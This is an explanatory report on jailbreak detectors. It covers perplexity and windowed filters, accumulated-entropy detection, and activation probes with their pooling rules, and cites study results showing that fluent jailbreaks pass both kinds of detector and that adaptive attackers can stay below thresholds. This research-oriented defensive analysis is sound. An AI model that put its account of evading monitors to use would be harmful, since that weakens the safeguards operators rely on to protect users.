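# Jailbreaks That Pass Both Perplexity Filters and Activation Monitors

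## Jailbreaks and the two kinds of detector

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI language model to give harmful help that its developers trained it to refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the person using the system. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that every frontier model the UK AI Security Institute had tested could still be jailbroken, though for some models the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

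Developers therefore run detectors alongside the model. A perplexity filter checks whether the prompt reads like ordinary text. An activation monitor checks whether the model's internal state looks harmful or abnormal while the model processes the prompt. Because the two measure different things, developers might hope that each will catch the attacks the other misses.

### From text to activations

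A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. Most of the probability goes to "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but it spreads over a dozen or so words after "My favourite colour is". To write an answer, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

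We can use the same probabilities to score text that somebody else wrote. Perplexity combines the probabilities the model assigned to each token in a prompt into a single number, the exponential of the average negative log-probability. It is high when the model gave many of the tokens low probabilities.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer recomputes each vector, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The model then converts the last layer's output into next-token probabilities. The activations are these vectors, one per token at every layer. Nobody decided in advance what the individual numbers should represent, but they carry a good deal of information about the text, often including whether it asks for something harmful.

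Activation monitors come in two kinds. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations labelled as coming from harmful or harmless requests or exchanges. An activation anomaly detector learns what normal activations look like and flags those that lie far from them. Both use activations that the model already computes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on every layer of a mid-sized open model requires about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for running even a small separate model over the same token.

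### One request through a defended system

When a user sends a request to a system with both detectors, a language model first measures the perplexity of the text. If the perplexity is above a set limit, the software rejects the prompt before the main model runs. Otherwise the main model processes the prompt, and the monitor scores the resulting activations. If that score is high, the system withholds the answer or passes the exchange to a slower check that uses more compute. If it is low, the model begins to answer. Some monitors keep scoring during the answer and can stop it partway through. An attack has to get past every detector, and even then the model may refuse.

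The system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built at Anthropic uses an activation monitor but no perplexity filter. A probe scores every exchange while the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is writing. If the score is high enough, a separate language model trained as a classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment, scoring live traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

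A perplexity filter needs only the text and a language model to score it, so anyone can install one. It does not measure meaning, so a harmful request in plain, correct English scores as ordinary text, while a harmless prompt full of odd characters may look suspicious. An activation monitor uses information closer to meaning, but normally only the model's operator can install it, and its builders have to fit it to each model separately. Its accuracy also depends on the examples used to build it. If an attack produces activations that resemble those of harmless requests, the monitor cannot detect it, even if the danger would be obvious to a person reading the prompt.

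### Three classes of prompt

The plain harmful request asks for the forbidden thing outright. It disguises nothing and relies on the model's training having a hole in it.

In the second class, the attacker appends a string of gibberish to the request, usually found by a computer search for strings that make refusal less likely. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites measurements by Alon and Kamfonas in which nearly 90% of such strings had a perplexity above 1,000. Text with a perplexity of 1,000 is about as unpredictable as tokens drawn at random from a thousand equally likely ones.

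A fluent jailbreak reads as ordinary language throughout, with a perplexity in the range of normal user text. Pratap and colleagues add a second condition to their definition, which is that no short stretch of the prompt carries the attack, so a defender cannot disarm it by cutting something out. They collected 100 such prompts already in public circulation and scored them with a perplexity filter at five settings. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 records. However, the prompts usually failed even with no defence in place. Four of the six open models in the study refused all 100 single-turn prompts, while the other two complied with 24 and 56.

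### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Every detector here produces a score, and its operator picks a threshold above which a prompt counts as suspicious. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) report counts that show the effect of this choice. They trained a probe on a middle layer of Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak safety training, and tested it on a public benchmark of 100 harmful requests and 100 matched harmless ones. The harmful requests came in all three forms.

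| Prompts (100 of each) | Blocked by the probe | Let through | Harmful answers per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 26 | 74 | – |
| Plain harmful request | 89 | 11 | 3 |
| Request with gibberish suffix | 22 | 78 | 29 |
| Fluent jailbreak | 0 | 100 | 73 |

The false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts that a detector flags, was 26% here. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the threshold to block 1% of a separate collection of 805 everyday instructions, but it did not keep the rate that low on harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. A false positive rate therefore means little unless one knows which harmless prompts it was measured on.

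The table lists block rates (the share of attack prompts that the detector stops) of 89%, 22% and 0%. The perplexity filter in the same study performed quite differently, blocking every prompt with the suffix and none of the plain or fluent ones.

The attack success rate, in the last column, is the share of attempts that end in a harmful answer, so it depends on the model as well as the detector. The probe missed 11 in 100 plain requests, but only 3 in 100 led to a harmful answer, because the model refused most of those the probe missed. With no detector, the three attack success rates were 7%, 32% and 74%, so the probe made practically no difference against fluent jailbreaks.

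A detector can also block many prompts while preventing few successful attacks. On Llama-2-7b-chat, a model that refuses much more readily, the probe blocked 48 of 100 fluent prompts, but the attack had succeeded on only one of those 48 requests when there was no detector. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found something similar for prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. For two commercial detectors, the attacks that got through worked 39 to 44% of the time and the ones they caught would have worked 37 to 46% of the time, so the detectors were not singling out the attacks most likely to work.

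AUROC measures a detector's performance without using a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probe in the table has an AUROC of 0.93, which means that a random plain harmful request from the benchmark scores higher than a random harmless prompt 93% of the time. The same probe blocked no fluent jailbreak, because the AUROC describes plain requests and the attack changed the scores. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack three times, and the highest score among the 300 resulting prompts was still below the threshold.

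### Why thresholds sit so high

An operator could catch more attacks by lowering the threshold. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a classifier on activations caught 71.2% of jailbreaks at a threshold of 0.5 and 59.5% at 0.9. The rarity of attacks keeps operators from lowering the threshold further.

If 1 in 10,000 prompts is an attack, a million prompts contain 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless prompts. A detector with a 1% false positive rate flags 9,999 of the harmless ones. Even if it catches every attack, it raises about 100 false alarms per attack, and a flagged prompt has roughly a 1% chance of being an attack. The classifier in *When Benchmarks Lie* had a 3.7% false positive rate at its higher threshold, which would mean about 370 false alarms per attack, while Anthropic's 0.05% would mean at most five.

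The assumed share of attacks matters as much as the detector. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) assumes that 1% of inputs are attacks, so a 1% false positive rate produces only about one false alarm per attack. For chat traffic, developers seem to expect something much closer to the first case. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds for Google's probes with a formula that weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The formula gives false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks less than half the weight of a miss.

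Setting a detector's threshold so that 99% of harmless prompts pass helps the attacker. A jailbreak can look unusual and still pass, as long as it looks less suspicious than the most suspicious 1% of harmless prompts.

### What the attacker knows

None of these rates means much unless we know what kind of attacker produced it. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box if they have little or none, and gray-box if they have something in between. For a model with detectors, it helps to distinguish three situations.

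The weakest attacker knows nothing about the detectors and uses whatever prompts are available. Pratap and colleagues study this attacker and argue that it is a fair test of a defence's basic assumptions, because a filter that misses prompts already in circulation can't be relied on to withstand tailor-made ones. But a detector that stops every old prompt may still fail on the first one adapted to it.

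A stronger attacker can query the defended system and learn from its replies. A numerical score reveals far more than a simple answer or refusal, and a bare refusal may not even show whether a detector or the model was responsible. The people Anthropic invited to break its system worked under roughly these conditions. Cunningham and colleagues report that in an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, these testers found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The probe and the second classifier both contributed to this result.

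The strongest attacker can read the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and can therefore compute the activations for any prompt in private. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do this. The detector's parameters and threshold may still be secret, but a careful tester assumes that they have leaked too. Alotaibi and Ahmed made this assumption, so their simulated attacker could check each candidate prompt against the filter and the probes exactly as the deployed system would. Researchers call an attack adaptive when the attacker chooses it with knowledge of the defence. NIST insists on testing against adaptive attacks because many defences have done well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones.

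### Two open questions

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a stack of detectors admits a prompt only if every detector in it admits that same prompt, so we learn little about the pair from attacks that each defeat one detector. Text that passes the perplexity filter might trigger the activation monitor, and text that evades the monitor might be gibberish that the filter would catch. Finding out whether one prompt can pass both requires running identical prompts through each detector.

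A perplexity filter that stops no fluent jailbreaks may still help an activation monitor, because it forces attackers to write readable text. For a given model, the text of the exchange determines the activations, and readable texts are a tiny fraction of all possible token strings. The strings that best disguise the model's internal state may be nearly all unreadable, in which case the filter makes the monitor harder to evade. But there are still an enormous number of readable texts, and an attacker needs only one that works.

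## How perplexity filters score a prompt

A perplexity filter runs the prompt through a language model and records the probability that the model gave each token, given the tokens before it. If the prompt has n tokens and the i-th has probability p_i, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

A prompt of four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, because the probabilities multiply to 1/256 and the fourth root of 256 is 4. Logarithms give the same result with addition instead of multiplication. The tokens' negative base-2 log probabilities are 1, 2, 3 and 2, which average to 2, and raising 2 to that average gives 4. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, each token was as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely options.

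In a short text, one improbable token can largely determine the perplexity. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives three examples scored with GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137. Replacing "good" with "bad" reverses the meaning and raises the perplexity to 237, less than double. Misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises it to 1,045, more than seven times the original, even though any reader would still understand the sentence.

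### Averages and windows

In a longer text, averaging can hide an odd passage. Suppose a prompt has 30 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 10, followed by 10 strange ones with a perplexity of 1,000. The base-10 logarithms of these values are 1 and 3, and their average over the 40 tokens is 1.5, so the whole prompt has a perplexity of 10^1.5, or about 32. In a 1,000-token prompt, the same 10 tokens would raise the perplexity only from 10 to about 10.5.

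A windowed filter deals with this by cutting the prompt into short stretches, computing the perplexity of each and keeping the highest. A 10-token window still scores 1,000 if it lines up exactly with the strange passage. But if the windows don't overlap and a boundary falls in the middle of the passage, two windows each contain five ordinary tokens and five strange ones, and both score 100. A 20-token window scores at most 100 wherever it falls, because at least half of its tokens are ordinary.

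Shorter windows average improbable tokens with fewer ordinary ones, but their scores are noisier. With a window of one token, the prompt's score depends only on its least probable token, so many harmless prompts can score high because they contain a surname or typo that no model would have predicted.

### Choosing a scoring model and a threshold

A perplexity filter can compute the probabilities with the model it protects or with a different one. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) reports that research on attacks typically uses the target model's own probabilities, while research on defences more often scores every prompt with one fixed model. Using the target model saves work, since it computes these probabilities anyway. A fixed model gives the operator one scale for all the systems the filter protects.

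The choice of scoring model matters because perplexity depends on both the text and the model. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that values from different language models are not comparable. A Finnish sentence may have low perplexity under a model trained on many languages and very high perplexity under one trained mostly on English web pages. An operator who set a threshold of 1,000 under GPT-2 therefore has to set it again after switching to another scoring model.

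The operator can set the threshold by scoring a collection of harmless prompts and picking the value that only 1% of them exceed, or by picking the value that best separates known attacks from known harmless prompts. The second method depends on which attacks are in the collection, so the threshold may be badly placed for other kinds of attack.

NVIDIA distributes a ready-made version in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to language model applications. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* specifies GPT-2 Large as the scoring model and gives example thresholds for two checks. One flags a prompt if the perplexity of its beginning or end exceeds 1,845.65, which helps catch gibberish attached to a readable request. The other divides the prompt's length by its perplexity and, according to the code's reference page, NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.jailbreak_detection.heuristics.checks*,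 flags the prompt if the result is too high. With the example threshold of 89.79, a prompt of length 1,800 and perplexity 20 scores 90 and is flagged. This second check flags long, predictable text, whereas a perplexity filter normally flags unpredictable text. Many role-play jailbreaks are long and predictable, but the check can also flag harmless text with those traits, such as a pasted news article.

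### The first filters, in 2023

Perplexity filters for jailbreaks date from the summer of 2023, soon after researchers published an automated method for finding gibberish suffixes. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 prompts with that method and scored them with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. After excluding prompts that still had the method's placeholder text instead of a real suffix, they found that all the remaining prompts were above 200.

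For comparison, Alon and Kamfonas scored about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven collections. Most prompts in proper English scored low, but some harmless prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. These tended to be single words or short phrases, often containing foreign words, math, code, misspellings or unusual symbols. The best single threshold was 997. They concluded that a filter using perplexity alone would reject too many legitimate users.

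They then took length into account as well. A prompt with a gibberish suffix is fairly long because it contains a complete request plus the suffix, whereas the harmless prompts with enormous perplexities were mostly very short. They trained a small classifier on perplexity and length and compared it with plain perplexity thresholds using F2, a score that combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) with the block rate and gives the block rate more weight. The classifier scored 94.2% on the test set, compared with 87.2% for a threshold of 1,000.

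The classifier caught 355 of the 359 suffix attacks in the test set but missed all 23 hand-written jailbreaks. Alon and Kamfonas reported that the hand-written prompts had perplexities like those of regular text and fell among the harmless prompts on a plot of perplexity against length.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild et al., 2023) tested two perplexity filters on five open chat models, each of which scored the prompts with its own probabilities. One filter scored the whole prompt, and the other scored it in 10-token windows. Each filter's threshold was the highest perplexity it found in AdvBench, a standard collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so every request in that collection passed by design. Both filters blocked all the suffix attacks on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, which had succeeded 79% and 96% of the time without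 a filter. Across the five models, the only attacks that got through were 1% of those on ChatGLM-6B, which passed the whole-prompt filter.

On a set of harmless everyday instructions, the plain filter wrongly flagged 6% of prompts on average and the windowed filter 9%. The windowed rate ranged from about 2.5% on one model to 16% on another, even with the same instructions and the same method for setting the threshold. Jain and colleagues judged that losing about one harmless query in ten would be untenable. They suggested applying another defence to high-perplexity prompts, or using high perplexity as one of several signals for spotting malicious users, instead of rejecting the prompts outright.

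An adaptive attack searched for suffixes that would keep perplexity low and make the model comply, but it did not achieve both. When the search gave low perplexity the most weight it could without making the attack useless, nearly all the suffixes passed the plain filter but only 20% passed the windowed one, and the prompts were about as effective as the bare request.

Jain and colleagues attributed this to the weakness of the search methods then available, and they left open whether better ones would appear. Several later automated attacks do search better, producing suffixes whose perplexity overlaps that of normal user text, so the encouraging 2023 result is no longer good evidence of what an adaptive attacker can do.

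### Three thousand records and no alarm

Hand-written jailbreaks never needed a better search method to pass perplexity filters. In a 2026 audit by Pratap and colleagues, a filter that scored prompts in 10-token windows flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks.

The 3,000 records contain only 100 different prompts, so they are weaker evidence than 3,000 different prompts would be. If we treat the prompts as a random sample, zero detections in 100 is still compatible with a true block rate of 3 or 4%, which would hardly change the conclusion. The windows made no difference. A window helps when a short stretch of the prompt is much less predictable than the rest, and these prompts had no such stretch.

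The software's separate heuristic, based on token ratios, removed 803 records in which the perplexity signal was below the threshold. This may partly explain why the average attack success rate was slightly lower with the filter (11.5%) than without it (13.3%), though one model that refused every prompt without the filter complied with 5% of them with it. Differences this small could easily be noise between runs.

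Nobody had adapted the prompts to the filter. Such a test would make many defences look stronger than they are, but this filter still failed, so an attacker who writes in ordinary sentences gets past it without needing to know it exists.

An operator could not lower the threshold enough to catch these jailbreaks without also rejecting most legitimate prompts. Pratap and colleagues found that the jailbreaks' perplexity was at or below the range for harmless prompts, and lower than the harmless average.

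### Code, web addresses and mathematics

When Google tried perplexity filters on its Gemini models, the filters missed attacks and raised false alarms. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied attacks in which someone plants instructions in content, such as an email, that Gemini later reads on a user's behalf. The filter scored the retrieved email, the part of the input the attacker controls.

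The filter worked well against one of the attacks in the study, which produced strings of more or less random tokens. Shi and colleagues tried several window sizes and found that 20 tokens worked best on their data. At that size, the filter caught 81% of these attacks with no false alarms on a set of harmless emails, and about 90% at a false positive rate of 1%. The two other attacks were in natural language and caused no spikes in perplexity. On Gemini 2.0, with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the most effective attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, even though the attacker had not adapted to the filter.

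The best window was twice as long as the one Jain and colleagues chose. The odd passages and the surrounding text both differed, so other developers cannot assume that either length will suit their own filters.

Shi and colleagues also warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so a single threshold and window may not suit every topic. They expect this limitation but do not report a false positive rate for such text. Their rates come from emails, and a threshold that passes 99% of emails might do much worse in a coding assistant, where much of the input is code. Alon and Kamfonas recorded very high scores for short harmless prompts containing code and symbols, which suggests that the worry is justified.

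An operator could set a different threshold for each kind of text. That would reduce the false alarms, but it would not help catch fluent jailbreaks, because they look like ordinary prose and the filter would apply the threshold for ordinary prose.

### Adding up uncertainty along the prompt

Neither an average over the whole prompt nor the highest-scoring window is good at detecting a long run of mildly unusual tokens, as opposed to a short burst of very unusual ones. Token-by-token detectors date to 2023, when Hu, Wu and colleagues proposed judging each token by its probability and context in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (ICML 2026), Alshaalan and Rodrigues treat the prompt as a series of measurements and look for where the series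 changes.

What they measure is entropy, which describes how widely the model spreads its probability before the next token arrives. If the model gives each possible token v the probability p(v), then

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

If a model gives four tokens equal probability and all others zero, the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39. If it gives one token 97% and three others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.17. Perplexity uses the probability of the token that came next, whereas entropy depends only on how the predicted probability is spread across tokens. After "The capital of France is", the entropy is low even if the next token turns out to be nonsense.

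Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that readable suffixes produced by automated search often raise entropy and keep it high, even when the overall perplexity is unremarkable. Their intuition is that many tokens are plausible where the model is uncertain, so the search has more to choose from without making the text look odd.

The method measures upward shifts in entropy against a baseline from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. It first takes the median entropy of the system prompt's tokens. It then calculates the spread, which is the median distance of those entropies from that median, multiplied by 1.4826 to put it on the scale of a standard deviation. Each token in the user's message gets a standardized value, which is its entropy minus the median, divided by the spread. If the median is 2 and the median distance is 0.5, the spread is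 about 0.74, and a token with an entropy of 3 has a standardized value of about 1.35. Using medians keeps a few extreme tokens in the system prompt from distorting the baseline.

The detector then accumulates these values with a rule called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Write Z_t for the standardized value of token t and W_t for the running sum, which starts at zero:

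$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t - k)$$

The rule subtracts a constant slack k at every step, which Alshaalan and Rodrigues set to zero in their main experiments. Values above the baseline raise the sum and values below it lower the sum, but never below zero. When the sum reaches a threshold h, the detector raises an alarm. It estimates that the suffix began just after the last token at which the sum was zero.

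Suppose that six tokens have the standardized values 0.2, −0.5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and that the threshold is 3.5.

| Token | Standardized entropy | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 |

At token 2 the sum would be −0.3, so the rule resets it to zero. The sum passes 3.5 at token 6, which triggers the alarm. The last zero was at token 2, so the estimated onset is token 3. No single value in the series is unusual. If standardized entropies followed a normal distribution, about one harmless token in six would be 1 or higher, though four in a row would be less common. A detector that judged tokens one at a time would flag too many harmless ones if its threshold were low enough to catch this series.

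With a slack of 0.5 instead of zero, the sum would have reached only 2 by token 6 and would not yet have triggered an alarm. The slack keeps small, persistent drifts from accumulating. Without it, the sum can keep rising during a harmless prompt whose entropy is slightly higher than the system prompt's. A prompt's final score is the highest value the sum reaches, so a longer prompt has more chances to score high.

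### A benchmark on which perplexity is useless

To test the detector on attacks and harmless prompts that perplexity filters can't tell apart, Alshaalan and Rodrigues assembled 1,012 of each for each of six open models. Each attack prompt is a harmful request followed by a suffix from one of five families of automated attack, some of which produce gibberish and others readable text. Half of the harmless prompts are questions from a multilingual collection, and the other half are varied instructions. Alshaalan and Rodrigues sampled the harmless prompts to match the perplexity distribution of three of the families designed for fluency.

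On the benchmark, perplexity alone has an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51, about the same as guessing. This result follows from how the benchmark was built and does not measure how often perplexity fails on real traffic.

The important comparison is between the new detector and the windowed filter. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried windows of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens and kept the best one for each model. They report F1, which weights precision and block rate equally. On a benchmark that is half attacks, a detector that flags every prompt gets an F1 of 0.67, so that is the baseline for judging the scores.

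| Model | Perplexity (AUROC) | Best window (F1) | Accumulated entropy (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The new detector clearly beat the windowed filter on the two Llama models and the larger Qwen, had a small advantage on two others, and had none on Vicuna-7B, where the windowed filter also had the better AUROC (0.85 against 0.82). The best window was a single token on two models, 10 tokens on three and 15 on one. The 20-token window was never the best, as one would expect if longer windows mix the suffix with ordinary text. Raising the slack to 0.5 made the new detector worse than the windowed filter on both Vicuna models, while a negative slack, which lies outside the classical method,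 improved the new detector's F1 on all six models.

The entropy detector's estimate of where the attack sits is more impressive. On Llama-2-7B, 80% of its alarms fell inside an attack's suffix and the other 20% came from harmless prompts, so it never fired on the request before the suffix. For the windowed filters, 17% to 46% of alarms fell entirely inside the suffix. Many of the others came from windows that straddled its beginning, and a third or more came from harmless prompts. The detector's accumulated sum would therefore be a much better guide for an operator who wanted to cut out the suspicious part of a prompt.

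Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested on Llama-2-7B whether the improvement comes from entropy or from the accumulation. They ran each method on both entropy and the negative log-probability of each token, which is the quantity that perplexity averages.

| Method | Negative log-probability (F1) | Entropy (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Single-token window | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Accumulating either signal adds 12 to 14 points. Entropy is the weaker of the two by almost 6 points, but the rest of the paper uses it because the system prompt supplies a natural baseline for entropy and not for the other signal. So the perplexity filter's raw data still carried information about these fluent suffixes, and much of the loss came from how the older filters summarised that data.

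### How far the result reaches

An F1 of 0.82 on a balanced benchmark is far too low for a detector that an operator would use to reject prompts. On a smaller test set that Alshaalan and Rodrigues built separately, also matched on perplexity, the detector caught 84% of the attacks and flagged 29% of the harmless prompts. When they chose harmless prompts with about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks, the detector's false positive rate fell to 18%, while a filter with a 15-token window flagged 99% of the harmless prompts. They retuned the thresholds for each condition, so the comparison shows how well each signal could separate the groups, not how a deployed filter would perform if its traffic changed suddenly. Even 18% is far above the false positive rates that developers accept for chat traffic.

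The entropy detector's advantage over the windowed filter also depends on tuning the threshold on the same kind of attack. In a further test, the threshold was tuned without one family of attacks and then tested on that family. With the slack at zero, the entropy detector averaged an F1 between 0.45 and 0.49 across three versions of the test, and the windowed filter averaged between 0.47 and 0.51. These figures are lower than the earlier ones partly because a single family supplies few attacks against the same number of harmless prompts. The comparison also somewhat favors the windowed filter, which got its best window for each case. Still, the entropy detector lost its earlier lead of up to 8 points, and regained only a small lead with the negative slack.

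Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested only automatically generated suffixes placed at the end of the user's message. They leave other positions, and instructions hidden in retrieved documents, to future work. They also did not test jailbreaks written by people, where the whole text carries the attack and nothing may change partway through. Their method relies on the observation that ordinary requests, including malicious ones, have entropies similar to the system prompt's. A role-play prompt written by a person may well have similar entropies too.

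The authors also did not test the detector against attackers who adapt to it. Some of the suffixes had been optimized to get past a guard model, but none to keep entropy near the baseline, and the authors acknowledge that attackers may try this. Jain and colleagues' filter looked strong against the search methods of 2023 but lost much of its value when those methods improved. Until someone tests accumulated entropy against adaptive attacks, its scores apply only to attacks made without knowledge of it.

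### Deciding when to call a guard model

A detector with many false alarms can still save compute if an alarm only triggers a second check. A guard model is a separate language model that classifies prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, and running one on every prompt takes a lot of compute. Alshaalan and Rodrigues's detector sends a prompt to Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, only if the accumulated entropy is high enough. The system treats all other prompts as harmless.

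The gate was tested on a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 724 (4.2%) were suffix attacks. The harmless prompts again had high perplexity by design. Without the gate, the first version of Llama Guard took about half a second per prompt and caught 85% of the attacks. Setting the gate at the threshold that gave the highest F1 reduced calls to Llama Guard by 22%. A higher threshold avoided 42% of the calls (7,301), and the F1 stayed at 0.82 to two decimal places. A gate based on windowed perplexity avoided 18% of the calls at a comparable F1, and one based on plain perplexity avoided eight calls in total.

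| Gate for the first Llama Guard | Guard calls saved | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85% |
| Plain perplexity | 0.0% | 84% |
| Windowed perplexity (5 tokens) | 18% | 83% |
| Accumulated entropy | 42% | 82% |

Without a gate, Llama Guard 2 caught 67% of the attacks. Gating it with accumulated entropy cut calls by 34% and lowered the share of attacks caught to 65%.

A gate can only lower the share of attacks caught, because the guard model never checks the prompts that the gate lets through. With the first Llama Guard, the share fell by about 3 points, or some 20 of the 724 attacks. The F1 held up because precision rose from 77% to 81%, as the gate also kept away some harmless prompts that the guard would have flagged by mistake.

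The only attacks in the stream were suffixes, so it left out plain harmful requests, which would worry an operator most. A plain request has no suffix to raise the running sum. If its entropy stays close to that of the system prompt, the gate will send it past the guard model, even though the guard model might detect it at once.

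## How supervised probes read harmfulness from activations

Probes can catch the plainly worded harmful requests that perplexity filters let through, but how well they do so depends on their training. Their training is supervised, meaning every example has a label.

### Fitting a linear probe

Developers first collect labelled examples. A couple of hundred can be enough to train a probe that looks excellent. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

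The developers then run each example through the model and record the activations at one or more layers. They have to find the best layer and tokens by trial, and the best choice can vary with the attack. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a probe on the last token of the user's message caught 71% of the attacks in one dataset, while a probe on the last token before the model's answer caught 29%. On another dataset, probes at these positions caught 43% and 65%, respectively.

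A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation vector. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. For token j with activation vector x_j, the score is

$$s_j = w \cdot x_j + b$$

If the vector were just (1, 3), with weights (2, −0.5) and a constant of −1, the score would be 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

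The usual way to find the weights is logistic regression. It converts a score into a probability of harm with the function

$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

so a score of 0 means 50%, a score of 5 means 99.3% and a score of −1 means 27%. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. A harmful example that the probe rates at 99% adds only 0.01 to the total, and one that it rates at 1% adds 4.6.

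Schwarz used an even simpler method. It subtracts the average activation vector of the harmless examples from that of the harmful ones and uses the difference as the weights. A prompt scores high if its activations lie far along the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one.

Finally, the developers combine the token scores into one score for the prompt and set a threshold. Schwarz set the threshold so that 95% of a second batch of harmful requests scored above it. This threshold blocks most similar requests but does not limit false alarms.

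### From token scores to one verdict

Suppose that a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which 10 adjacent ones score 5 and the rest score −1. Mean pooling takes the average of all n scores:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j$$

The result is (50 − 990)/1,000 = −0.94, almost the same as if every token scored −1. The harmless text dilutes the signal, just as ordinary words dilute a strange passage's effect on a perplexity filter's score.

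The remedy is also similar. A rolling-window probe averages the scores in every stretch of m adjacent tokens and keeps the highest average:

$$f_{\text{window}} = \max_{t}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=t-m+1}^{t} s_j$$

With m = 10, one window covers exactly the 10 high-scoring tokens, so the prompt scores 5. Because the window moves one token at a time, no boundary can split the passage.

A moving average has a similar effect with less bookkeeping. Kramár and colleagues credit the idea to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, who found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model they protected. At each token the probe mixes the new score with the previous average, and the prompt's score is the highest value reached:

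$$e_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)e_{j-1}, \qquad f_{\text{EMA}} = \max_j e_j$$

With α = 0.5, each new token counts for half of the average. In the example, the average rises from −1 to 2 after the first high-scoring token, to 3.5 after the second, and to 4.99 after the tenth.

Attention pooling learns which tokens should count. Each token gets a second score, u_j, from a second set of weights, and its influence grows exponentially with that score:

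$$f_{\text{attention}} = \frac{\sum_j e^{u_j} s_j}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

If u is 5 higher for the 10 tokens than for the others, each of the 10 counts about 148 times as much as an ordinary token, and the prompt scores 2.6. The probe can update this score as new tokens arrive by keeping running totals of the numerator and denominator, so its total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text.

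The table shows the results of these rules on three invented prompts, with a plain maximum over tokens for comparison. All tokens except the high-scoring ones score −1, and a probe with a threshold of 0 would flag any positive result.

| Rule | 10 adjacent high tokens in 1,000 | 1 high token in 1,000 | 10 adjacent high tokens in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.94 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 2.6 | −0.2 | −0.99 |
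| Best 10-token window | 5 | −0.4 | 5 |
| Moving average | 4.99 | 2 | 4.99 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 5 |

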